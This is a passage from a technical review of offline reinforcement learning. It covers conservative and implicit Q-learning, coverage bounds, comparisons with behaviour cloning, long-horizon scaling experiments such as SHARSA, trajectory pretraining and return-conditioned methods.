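Implicit Q-learning uses two separate losses so that it can favour good actions while averaging over the outcomes of each action. Otherwise, a lucky outcome could make a bad action look good. If an operator releases the cup slightly too early and it happens to land upright, a method that favoured good outcomes would treat early release as a good action, even though it usually breaks the cup.

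Finally, the policy learns by behaviour cloning, with each recorded action weighted by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. With $\beta = 1$, the quick placement gets about 3,000 times the weight of the slow one. With $\beta = 0$, all the weights are equal and the method is plain behaviour cloning.

### What caution costs

Both methods keep the policy near the data, which hurts when most of the data are bad. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues' theory illustrates this for conservative Q-learning. If a policy always takes an action that the operators took with probability $p$, its penalty in that state is proportional to $1/p - 1$. This is 1 for an action the operators took half the time and 99 for one they took 1% of the time. A good action that is rare among poor recordings therefore needs a very large advantage before the method will adopt it.

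Experiments show the same tendency. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated walking and running robots as the share of random behaviour mixed into the expert recordings grew. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also say that the method's value estimates tend to be too low.

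Implicit Q-learning has a different limit. In theory, its value for a state can't exceed that of the best action recorded there, so if both operators had placed the cup slowly, it would not have learned to prefer a faster placement. Raising $\tau$ brings $V$ closer to the value of the best recorded action but can make the method less reliable. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high $\tau$ cut implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2%. Changing the policy's learning rate cut it by 14.4%, and leaving out the rescaling of rewards cut it by 17.2%. A developer who has only a fixed dataset can't compare settings by running the robot and has to choose them some other way.

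### Coverage, and why it isn't enough

Coverage has a precise definition. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of the dataset in which that happens. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If the best policy closes the gripper around a cup in 0.3% of its steps, and that action makes up 0.001% of the steps in a dataset of clumsy attempts, the ratio for that action is 300. Recordings of the best policy give a coefficient of 1. If the dataset lacks something the best policy does, the coefficient is infinite.

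Theorists often assume a stronger condition called concentrability, under which the ratio stays below some limit for every policy the agent could follow. A dataset that satisfies it must include every way the agent could drop the cup as well as the good ways of placing it. Theorists also usually assume realizability, which means that the right value function is among those the critic could learn. These conditions resemble those under which ordinary supervised learning works.

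Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that offline reinforcement learning can fail badly over a long horizon. In their setting, a list of $d$ numbers describes each state and action, and the true value is always a weighted sum of those numbers. Even when the data are spread as evenly as possible over all $d$ numbers, estimating the value of a single policy takes on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples in some problems, where $H$ is the number of steps in the horizon. With $d = 20$ and $H = 10$, that is ten billion samples.

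At each step in the example, the policy reaches a state that is missing from the data. The critic can calculate that state's value from the recorded states, but doing so multiplies any errors in their estimated values by $\sqrt{d/2}$, or about 3.2 when $d$ is 20. After ten steps, the error is 100,000 times as large. Learning whether the policy is worth 0 or 1 then requires distinguishing a fair coin from one that comes up heads 50.0005% of the time.

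Wang, Foster and Kakade's data cover the features that describe the states but leave out some states that the policy visits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore assume concentrability in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which requires the data to cover the states that policies visit. They also give the learner only two candidate value functions, one of which is guaranteed to be correct.

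Their example amounts to one decision. An agent can take a sure payment worth 3/8 of a prize, or press a button that sends it to one of an enormous number of rooms. Some of the rooms that the button reaches lead to a prize. The dataset also contains visits to decoy rooms, which the button never reaches. The learner has to work out which of two worlds it is in:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
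| Share of rooms that the button can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a prize from a reachable room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Prizes per recorded room visit | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Best decision | Take the payment | Press the button |

Both worlds have the same number of prizes, so to tell them apart the learner needs to know which rooms the button reaches and what happens in those rooms. The data might show the button leading to room 4,071, but with so many rooms there is probably no record of what happened there. The value functions don't help, because within each world every room has the same value, decoy or not.

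Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow at least with the cube root of the number of states. Up to a constant factor, a million states would require at least 100 samples, which is few. But a robot's states include everything its camera might show, and $10^{30}$ states would require at least ten billion. The proof relies on rooms that no policy can reach, which may seem contrived, so they also prove a version in which all the data come from real policies. Even in that version, learning can require a number of samples that grows with the number of states, or exponentially with the coverage limit or the horizon.

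*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) examines a further assumption that theorists often add, that the model can also represent the result of every Q-learning update. It shows that learning can still take an unreasonable number of samples when the data cover only the best policy. The data may narrow the possibilities to a few value functions without showing which policy is safe to use. When the best action is clearly better than the next best, the number of samples required in the paper's example falls to the order of $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the two. A gap of 0.1 gives about 100 samples, and a gap of 0.01 about 10,000.

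These are all worst cases, and nobody has shown that real tasks such as folding laundry resemble them. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, as in much software and some games, concentrability and a model that can represent the right value function are enough for learning. Wang, Foster and Kakade also show that learning is feasible for a policy that stays close to the data. Their bound on the squared error multiplies together a factor for the mismatch between the policy and the data at each step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.05 per step comes to 131, and a factor of 1.5 to about $4 \times 10^{17}$. This is a good argument for the caution of conservative and implicit Q-learning, and also a reason to doubt that either can move a policy far from the behavior people recorded.

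### When it beats copying

If offline reinforcement learning has to stay near the data, behaviour cloning might do just as well with less trouble. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, using conservative Q-learning as the offline method. Two of them had helped develop conservative Q-learning, so they had some reason to hope it would do better.

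Their theory covers tasks whose total reward is at most 1, such as those that end in success or failure. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward that each method loses, compared with the best policy, is at most

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of recorded transitions. The first term for cloning doesn't contain $N$. With $C^* = 1.01$ and a horizon of 100 steps it is 0.5, so a clone could lose half the reward however many recordings it learned from. Everything in the formula for offline reinforcement learning shrinks as $N$ grows.

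If the data come from a perfect expert, so that $C^*$ is exactly 1, no method can improve on cloning in the worst case. Offline reinforcement learning can do better under small departures from this, such as when the robot starts from positions that the expert rarely started from, or when only a few moments in the task matter. For example, a gripper can approach a cup along many paths, but it has to close in the right place. Rewards let the learner learn that most approaches are fine, whereas a cloned policy is trained to reproduce whichever one the operator took.

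The largest predicted gain from offline reinforcement learning over cloning comes with data from a noisy expert, one that sometimes strays and recovers. If the data still cover what the best policy does, the loss from offline reinforcement learning grows with $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the task length, while the loss from cloning a perfect expert grows with $H$. Making a task four times as long would double the loss from offline reinforcement learning and quadruple the loss from cloning.

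They tested this on simulated tasks, with these success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data, untuned | The same, tuned | Conservative Q-learning, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
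| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% | not tested |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Using a hammer (human data) | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% | not tested |
| Opening a door (human data) | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% | not tested |

With expert data, the untuned method beat cloning on only one of the eleven tasks in the full comparison. After tuning, it won on eight, though some margins were small. The tuning used only the dataset, whereas cloning benefited from trials because Kumar and colleagues reported its best version from each training run. They acknowledge that their tuning procedure doesn't solve every problem of this kind.

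Offline reinforcement learning had a much larger advantage over cloning with noisy data, especially on longer tasks. On the longest of the three grasping tasks, which takes 80 steps, success rose from 14.5% with cloning to 85.7% with offline reinforcement learning, using the same amount of data. The pattern was the same on seven Atari games, which can last 27,000 steps. But the noise in the grasping data came from imperfect scripts running in a simulator, where dropping an object does no damage. Someone would have to produce similar data on real robots and label which attempts succeeded.

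### New situations

The experiments above test a policy on the task its data came from, but a generalist agent would often face tasks and environments that its data don't include. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mediratta and others in which popular offline methods did no better than cloning in new environments. A common explanation is that the methods are too cautious. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the amount of caution matters less than its consistency across situations that are really the same.

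Their test is a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for a target at the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder can sit anywhere on the circle, and the right movement is the same from every position, apart from the rotation. They trained a network on deliberately pessimistic values from four shoulder positions, then tested it at others. The score stayed at 0.99 out of 1 when they lowered the values in the same way at all four positions, even when the values were up to ten points too low. It fell to 0.23 when the pessimism differed between positions.

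Real datasets produce uneven pessimism, because operators record some situations more thoroughly than others. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained implicit Q-learning on data from a single shoulder position and tried to teach it the symmetry:

| Data | No help | Rotated copies added to the data | Penalty for answering differently on rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
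| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The penalty made poor data almost as useful as good data, but this is one small task, and the researchers knew its symmetry in advance and built it in. Nobody can write down an equivalent rule for how one kitchen resembles another.

More varied data may supply some of this automatically. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on recordings of several agents acting together in four kinds of simulated environment. Models trained on one task did poorly on new tasks, but models trained on many tasks did much better, and larger models did better still. The paper contrasts these results with Mediratta's findings.

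*Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a model that is given a written description of each new task and a small amount of data from it. On unseen tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the model succeeded only 52.3% of the time, though two earlier methods did worse, at 43.5% and 35.9%.

### Which requirements bind for a generalist agent

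Rewards are the easiest requirement to meet when a task clearly succeeds or fails. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their robots a reward of 1 for finishing a job and 0 otherwise, so even a job lasting several minutes, such as making tea, needed only one judgement per attempt. Rewards become harder to supply as the number of tasks grows, because a recording made for one job needs new rewards before it can be used to train for another. They are hardest to supply where people disagree about the aim, as with cancer treatment.

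Coverage is harder to get, because offline reinforcement learning gains most from recordings that include mistakes and recoveries, whereas robot collections such as DROID consist mostly of successes. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) makes the related point that offline methods suit large datasets of mixed quality better than robot datasets, where successful demonstrations are easier to select. Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control still relies mainly on cloning and other imitation, and the shortage of recorded failures may be one reason. Collectors could fix this shortage by keeping their failures and labeling them. If a task is missing from the data entirely, $C^*$ is infinite, the guarantees give no assurance, and the agent depends on what its model has learned from other tasks.

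Choosing between policies without trying them out is mainly a problem where trials are dangerous. A robot company can test ten versions of a policy on its own machines in an afternoon, but a hospital can't test ten ways of dosing patients. Wang, Foster and Kakade's result is a reason not to trust an estimate from old records when the new policy differs much from what the doctors did. Offline learning is therefore hardest to check where it is most needed. Where trials are safe, the agent can also learn from them, so a developer has little reason to use them only for testing. Wang, Li and colleagues did this with 16 robots. They started with offline reinforcement learning, continued training on the robots' own attempts, and reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks.

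## Whether offline reinforcement learning improves with more data

Language models improve fairly predictably with more text. If offline reinforcement learning improved as steadily with more recorded behaviour, its demands on the data would matter less, because a company could keep recording. A single model can improve by learning more tasks, or by learning harder tasks with many more steps between the start and the reward. Researchers have had a fair amount of success with adding tasks and much less with lengthening them.

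### More tasks

*Pre-training generalist agents using offline reinforcement learning* (Kumar and Levine, 2023) describes an early success, in which a single network of 80 million parameters learned many Atari games by conservative Q-learning. The games shared almost all of the network, which processed the screen image, but each had its own small final layer that output Q-values. This let the network reuse what the games had in common without the games interfering with one another. Q-learning networks had often got worse as they grew, but this one improved steadily with size.

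The recordings came from other programs that were learning to play. One dataset contained their whole learning runs, and the other only the first 20%, when they played badly. The Q-learning network was compared with a behaviour clone and "decision transformers", sequence models that imitate recorded play but are given a target score. Only the Q-learning network played better than the programs in its data, reaching about 80% of a human player's score. With two million transitions from a game it had never seen, it also outperformed the alternatives by 80% on average, even though the new data were of fairly high quality, which favours imitation.

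Several later projects trained large models on many tasks, including Q-Transformer (2023), for robots, and a 2024 study of offline learning with large models. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) cite these projects and argue that the models learned more tasks but not necessarily harder ones. Atari games can last thousands of steps, but many award points every few seconds, so the critic rarely has to connect an action with a reward far in the future.

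More recently, *REGEN* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. Developers often train a separate specialist model for each domain by online reinforcement learning, then discard the answers it produced during training. *REGEN* kept about 800,000 scored answers from three specialists, in mathematics, programming and following instructions, and used a balanced sample of 140,000 to train one generalist model with 1.5 billion parameters.

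The method gives less weight to wrong answers that the generalist is unlikely to write. If the generalist is a tenth as likely to produce an answer as the model that wrote it, the mistake counts for a tenth as much. The generalist matched one that learned directly from the three specialists, and its training took much less computation. Logs from online training are unusually good material for offline learning because a model in training makes many mistakes and every answer already has a reward, but someone still has to run the online training that produces them.

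### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues tested whether more data would help with harder tasks, using four simulated environments from OGBench, a standard collection of such tasks. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm has to solve the puzzle Lights Out by pressing the right combination of buttons on a board of 20 or 24. In the last, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze.

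Scripts generated the recordings by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places, without information about the goals the trained policies would later have to reach. For each environment, Park and colleagues compared datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. At DROID's 15 steps a second, recording a billion transitions from a single environment would take about 18,500 hours, nearly as much as all the public robot data that Ma and colleagues counted.

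The recordings contained no rewards, so the training program created them by picking a state as the goal and giving a reward for reaching it. For most of the methods, half of the critic's goals were states from later in the same recording, 30% were random states from the whole dataset, and the rest were the current state. This technique can add rewards to any recording of states and actions. It works only for goals that a state can express, such as a cube's position, and not for judgments such as whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly enough.

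They tested four standard methods:

- **Behaviour cloning**, using a flexible model that can represent several different ways of doing the same thing.
- **Implicit Q-learning**, which learns only from recorded actions.
- **Contrastive learning**, which trains a model to distinguish states that really followed an action from random ones. It estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is to reach a goal, without learning from its own earlier estimates.
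- **SAC+BC**, which trains a critic and a policy together and penalises the policy for departing from recorded actions.

None of the four methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. On the eight cubes, every method scored zero at every dataset size. On the 20-button puzzle, implicit Q-learning succeeded 8% of the time with a million transitions, 20% with ten million and 19% with a billion. At both of the larger sizes, it reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four. In the maze, contrastive learning succeeded 84% of the time with ten million transitions but 76% with a hundred million, with large differences between training runs.

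The same methods generally did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts, which makes it less likely that the recordings lacked something essential. Park and colleagues tested whether the networks were too small by enlarging SAC+BC up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. It improved on some tasks but still failed on the cubes. They also tried transformers, slower learning and training for five times as long. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none fixed the problem across the four tasks.

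The fourth premise of the argument against relying on existing methods was that offline reinforcement learning needs rewards and coverage. Here it had both, with datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size, and still failed. So the premise leaves out an obstacle on long tasks that better data would not remove.

### How errors build up over a long task

Park and colleagues blame the way a critic learns. A language model's target is a real word from the text, whereas the target in Q-learning depends on the critic's own estimate for the next state, which may be wrong. The value of an action 500 steps from the goal depends on a chain of 500 such estimates, and small errors in the same direction add up along the chain. This can happen even when the data include every possible action, so it is a separate problem from overestimating untried actions.

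They demonstrated the effect with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states, each with two actions. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point at every step until it reaches the end, so it has to memorise the right action for every state. The data covered both actions in every state.

The experiment compared ordinary one-step updates with 64-step updates. The 64-step target adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses the critic's estimate:

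$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n}, a), \qquad n = 64$$

For a lock with 4,096 states, 64-step updates reduce the chain from 4,096 estimates to 64. If each estimate added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total error would be about 410 with one-step updates and about 6 with 64-step updates.

Park and colleagues tested two learners on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. As the locks got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the other's. Both learners matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the end. A developer who watched only the training error would therefore miss the problem. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

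The errors are largest where the agent can tolerate them least. At the first state, a wrong action leaves the agent in place and adds one step, so the right and wrong actions differ by only one point. Near the end, a wrong action undoes almost the whole journey, so a much larger error would do no harm.

The lock test favours long updates because each 64-step recording in its data contained only right actions or only wrong ones, whereas real recordings mix the two. Park and colleagues don't claim that the problem is permanent, and they cite theoretical work on algorithms that avoid it.

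### Shortening the horizon

Long tasks also make the policy harder to learn. Even with a perfect critic, the right movement now may depend in a complicated way on a goal hundreds of steps away, just as the right turn at a junction depends on the whole maze. A hierarchical policy splits the problem between one model that picks a nearby subgoal and another that picks the movements to reach it.

SHARSA, the method that Park and colleagues propose, shortens the horizon for both the critic and the policy:

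1. It trains a high-level behaviour clone to predict where the recorded agent was 25 or 50 steps later, given the current state and the final goal.
2. It trains a low-level clone to predict the next action, given the current state and the subgoal.
3. It trains a critic to estimate how good each subgoal is, using updates of 25 or 50 steps. The critic learns the value of the recorded behaviour, so it never takes a maximum over untried actions.
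4. When the policy runs, the high-level clone proposes 32 subgoals, the critic picks the best, and the low-level clone moves towards it.

"Double SHARSA" uses a second critic to choose among the low-level actions as well. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after full training. The maze figures are for 100 million transitions and the others for a billion.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
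|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Nothing | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Contrastive learning | Nothing | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with multi-step updates | Critic's horizon | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Hierarchical cloning | Policy's horizon | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| Hierarchical implicit Q-learning | Policy's horizon | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
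| SHARSA | Both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The two versions of SAC+BC differ only in the length of their updates, so they give the cleanest comparison. Longer updates raised the score from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze, but didn't help with the cubes, where a hierarchy did. The two changes therefore seem to address different problems. Only the versions of SHARSA did reasonably well on all four tasks.

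More data still didn't reliably help. When the cube dataset grew from 100 million transitions to a billion, SHARSA's score fell from 36% to 21%. With a billion transitions, it reached the first of the five cube goals 99% of the time and the others almost never. No method ever reached the fifth goal of the 24-button puzzle. Hierarchical cloning, which doesn't use rewards, had the highest score on the cubes at a billion transitions, so the critic added nothing on the hardest task at that size.

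### What longer updates can hide

Longer updates can prevent a method from combining the best parts of different recordings. In the example of the two operators and the cup, one-step Q-learning could join one operator's quick grasp to the other's quick placement. A two-step update adds up the rewards as recorded, so it values both grasps at −12, and the quick grasp is marked down for the slow placement that followed. More recordings of the same two operators would not change these values. SHARSA and other methods with multi-step updates therefore assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

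*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) avoids this particular error by having the critic value a whole sequence of actions, so a quick grasp followed by a quick placement is valued separately from a quick grasp followed by a slow one. A policy that commits to a long sequence can't react to surprises, so the method's policy learns only the first part of the best sequence and observes the environment again before continuing. The method beat earlier ones on OGBench's six hardest environments.

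Valuing whole sequences has its own bias. Suppose an operator lifts a cup and carries on if it is steady, but tightens the grip if it slips. The recordings then contain "lift, carry on" only for cups that didn't slip, so the critic will rate that sequence as safe. A robot that follows it without looking will drop some cups. Li and colleagues prove that valuing whole sequences leads to a near-optimal policy if replaying the recorded actions without looking would have roughly the same results as in the recordings. The cup example doesn't meet this condition. They also prove a guarantee, under a different condition, for policies that look again after every action.

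Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that shortening the horizon can discard information that no amount of data will restore. In their simplest example, an agent chooses left or right at the start, then enters the same long corridor either way and has no more decisions to make. At the end it gets a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The learner sees only fixed-length excerpts that begin after the choice and stop before the reward. These excerpts are identical for both choices, so the learner can't determine which choice is better, even with infinitely many excerpts.

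The proof is sound but relies on strong assumptions. Its excerpts leave out the only decision that matters, whereas SHARSA trains on excerpts from anywhere in a recording, including the start. SHARSA's critic also estimates what happens after each excerpt ends, so information about the reward can reach earlier states, as long as the state in the corridor shows which way the agent went.

Training on short excerpts is risky when the observations omit something important. A robot might fill an opaque jar with salt or sugar, close the lid and carry the jar to a cook, who finds out much later which it was. Every camera image in between looks the same. One-step Q-learning would fail here too, because it passes value back through those identical images. An update long enough to reach from the filling to the tasting would succeed, so longer updates are safer than shorter ones in such cases.

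Another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples applies to learners that ignore everything after the excerpt. An agent can earn a point at each step by being greedy, but any greed brings a large penalty at the end. If a learner counts only the first 11 steps, a greedy agent appears to earn 11 points and a patient one none. With a penalty of 100, the greedy agent's true total is −89. Nidadala and Guthi call a problem safe to shorten if no two policies of different value produce the same excerpts. This definition is useful, but checking it for a real robot would require knowing how good the policies are, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

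### Learning short stretches first

A method from September 2026 attacks the chain of estimates more directly. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, split each recorded stretch in half, then split the halves, and so on down to single steps. The critic learns the single steps first, then pairs, then longer stretches. With a discount of 0.99, a goal 50 steps away is worth about 0.605. Two such stretches in a row are worth 0.605 × 0.605, or about 0.366, which is the correct value for 100 steps:

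$$V(s,g) = V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

Here $w$ is the midpoint between the start $s$ and the goal $g$. For a goal 1,024 steps away, the longest chain of estimates falls from 1,024 to 10, whereas 64-step updates would reduce it to 16. The calculation follows the recorded route, so it doesn't pick the most optimistic of several noisy estimates.

The recorded route may be a detour, however, so the method also uses multi-step updates that look for shortcuts through other recordings. These updates still form a longer chain. Jeon and Lee report that removing either part lowers performance. The method's average score on OGBench's five hardest long tasks was 64, compared with 55 for the best earlier method. The mathematics also assumes that an action always has the same result, which is more accurate for solving a puzzle than for handling a slippery cup.

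### What the simulations leave out

Park and colleagues made their test easier than reality to isolate the effect of the horizon. The policies received exact positions and joint angles instead of camera images, and exact coordinates for their goals. The datasets were large and varied enough to cover the tasks. Park and colleagues also removed some goals that might have required behaviour unlike anything in the data, including swapping the cubes in the two-cube version, and tuned each method separately for each task. Failures under these conditions are good evidence of a weakness in the methods, but the successes are much weaker evidence that SHARSA would control a real robot well.

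*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), by Park, Frans, Levine and Kumar, found that the omitted difficulties often hold offline reinforcement learning back. Turning a critic into a policy, and getting that policy to cope with new situations, can limit improvement with more data. A critic only rates actions, so a separate network has to learn to choose them. Implicit Q-learning originally trained that network with weighted cloning. The 2024 study got more out of larger datasets by moving the policy's action in the direction that raises the critic's rating, with a penalty for straying from the recorded action. Park and colleagues used implicit Q-learning with this change in the billion-transition tests, so weighted cloning does not explain its failures there.

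This approach has more difficulty choosing SHARSA's subgoals. An arm can move a millimetre to the left, but a button in the puzzle is either lit or not, so the critic can't be used to improve its state through small changes. In the puzzles, picking the best of 32 proposed subgoals worked much better.

More recordings of familiar situations may not solve the harder problem of generalising to new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to uneven pessimism, which comes from uneven coverage, and ten times as many recordings from the same few kitchens would leave the coverage just as uneven.

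At the Chinese market price of 500 to 1,000 yuan per hour, 18,500 hours of robot data would cost between 9 and 19 million yuan, or roughly $1.3 million to $2.6 million. A large company could afford that for a single kitchen, but collecting as much data for each of a thousand environments would cost more than a billion dollars, and the best methods would still fail at some of the longest tasks.

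## Self-supervised pretraining on unlabelled and suboptimal trajectories

Offline reinforcement learning failed at some long tasks even with a billion transitions. Liu and colleagues instead propose pretraining a model on trajectories that have no rewards and may show little skill, then adapting it to each task. Pretraining needs an objective, such as next-word prediction for language models. A trajectory contains several kinds of information, so many objectives are possible.

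### One failed attempt, six exercises

Suppose a robot tries to put a cup on a plate and fails. The recording has five states and four actions:

1. The gripper is above the cup. The robot lowers it.
2. The fingers are on either side of the cup. The robot closes them.
3. The cup is in the gripper. The robot lifts.
4. The cup is in the air but slipping. The robot moves towards the plate.
5. The cup lies on its side, 10 centimetres short of the plate.

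The recording has no rewards, and nobody has marked it as a failure. Liu and colleagues list eleven pretraining objectives with their loss functions and discuss contrastive prediction separately. Most of the eleven are variants of the six exercises below, where $\tau_{0:t-1}$ is everything recorded before step $t$.

| Exercise | Loss | What the model sees | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
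| Next action | $-\log P(a_t \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t)$ | Everything up to state 2 | Close the fingers |
| Masked pieces | $-\log P(\text{masked} \mid \text{unmasked})$ | The recording without state 3 and action 3 | Both missing pieces |
| Future state | $-\log P(s_t \mid \tau_{0:t-1})$ | Everything up to closing the fingers | The cup in the gripper |
| Action between two states | $-\log P(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$ | States 3 and 4 | Lift |
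| Action towards a goal | $-\log P(a_t \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, G_{t+i})$ | Everything up to state 3, with state 5 as the goal | Lift |
| Contrastive | Varies | State 2, state 3 and states from other recordings | Which state followed state 2 |

Masking is the most flexible pretraining task. One method in the survey by Liu and colleagues hides a random share of each trajectory, between 15% and 95%. If only the first and last states remain visible, the model has to work out how to get from one to the other. Liu and colleagues credit this similarity to goal-reaching for a masked model's ability to reach new goals without further training.

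The fifth exercise uses goal relabelling, as the experiments with a billion transitions did. If state 5 is the goal, the recording becomes a perfect demonstration of how to reach it, even though the cup ends up on its side 10 centimetres short of the plate. Each action can also be an example of how to reach every later state, so these four actions yield ten examples, and an episode of 324 steps yields more than 50,000. Most of these examples teach the robot to reach states that nobody wants, but some of the skills, such as lowering the gripper over a cup, are useful for other goals.

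### How much of this is new

Liu and colleagues present pretraining as an alternative to imitation and offline reinforcement learning, but much of their list consists of those two methods. Predicting the next action is behaviour cloning, and here it teaches the model to lift a slipping cup. Predicting the action towards a relabelled goal is behaviour cloning with an extra input. *RvS* (2021) likewise groups goal-conditioned and reward-conditioned prediction as one family of supervised methods. Training a critic on the relabelled goals instead is offline reinforcement learning. Three of the eleven objectives also use rewards, although the stated aim is to learn without them.

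The remaining exercises teach the model more about the environment than about the operator. Next-action prediction learns the operator's policy $\pi$, so a clumsy operator produces a clumsy model. Future-state prediction learns the environment's transition function $T$, which doesn't depend on who is acting. For example, a cup slips out of a loose grip in the same way whoever is holding it. Predicting the action between two states also depends little on the operator's skill, because often only one action could have caused the change.

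These models need a second stage because knowing what an action will do doesn't determine which action to take. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning is necessary when the pretraining data are mostly exploratory with a little near-expert data, or when the pretraining objective differs greatly from the final one. Both conditions normally hold for the reward-free pretraining on poor data that they propose.

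Evidence that pretraining helps is mixed. According to the survey, one group found that pretraining on many tasks helped more than pretraining on the target task alone, but another found that pretraining on several Atari games can make performance worse because the games look so different from one another.

### Asking for a high score

If the recordings do have rewards, a model can learn from bad recordings by learning how bad they are. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, trace this idea to "upside-down" reinforcement learning, which makes the return an input. During training, the model sees the state and the return the recording went on to achieve, and predicts the action. After training, the developer gives it a high return as the input. The Decision Transformer does this with the same kind of network as a language model.

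The method can mistake luck for skill. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate this with a single choice among three actions. The safe action always pays 1. The first gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, which implies a loss of 6 the other half. The second gamble never pays exactly 1. Suppose 300 recordings contain 100 of each action:

| Action | Recordings | Recordings with a return of 1 | Average return |
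|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| First gamble | 100 | 50 | −2.5 |
| Second gamble | 100 | 0 | Negative |

A model asked for a return of 1 copies the 150 recordings that achieved it. A third of those are lucky gambles, so the model gambles a third of the time and its return averages −0.17. The 50 recordings in which the same gamble lost have a different return, so they don't make the model gamble less. Three million recordings would have the same proportions and produce the same policy.

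No other target return would help here, because the safe action only ever pays 1. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe another gamble in which a better target solves the problem, and one in which no target does. Their general formula for the learned policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

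where $\beta$ is the recorded behaviour and $g$ the requested return. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but operators chose it only 10% of the time, and a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and operators chose it 90% of the time. Successes are then equally common with each action (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a model asked for success picks each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time. That is much better than the operators' 18%, but always choosing the good action would give 90%.

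Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best policy if actions have nearly predictable results and the requested return is reasonably common in the data. If a step has an unexpected result with probability $\epsilon$, and a share $\alpha$ of recordings reach the requested return, the shortfall is at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 2)H^2$ for a task of $H$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound is 1.2 points out of a possible 10 for a 10-step task. For a 100-step task it is 120 points out of a possible 100, so it gives no useful guarantee.

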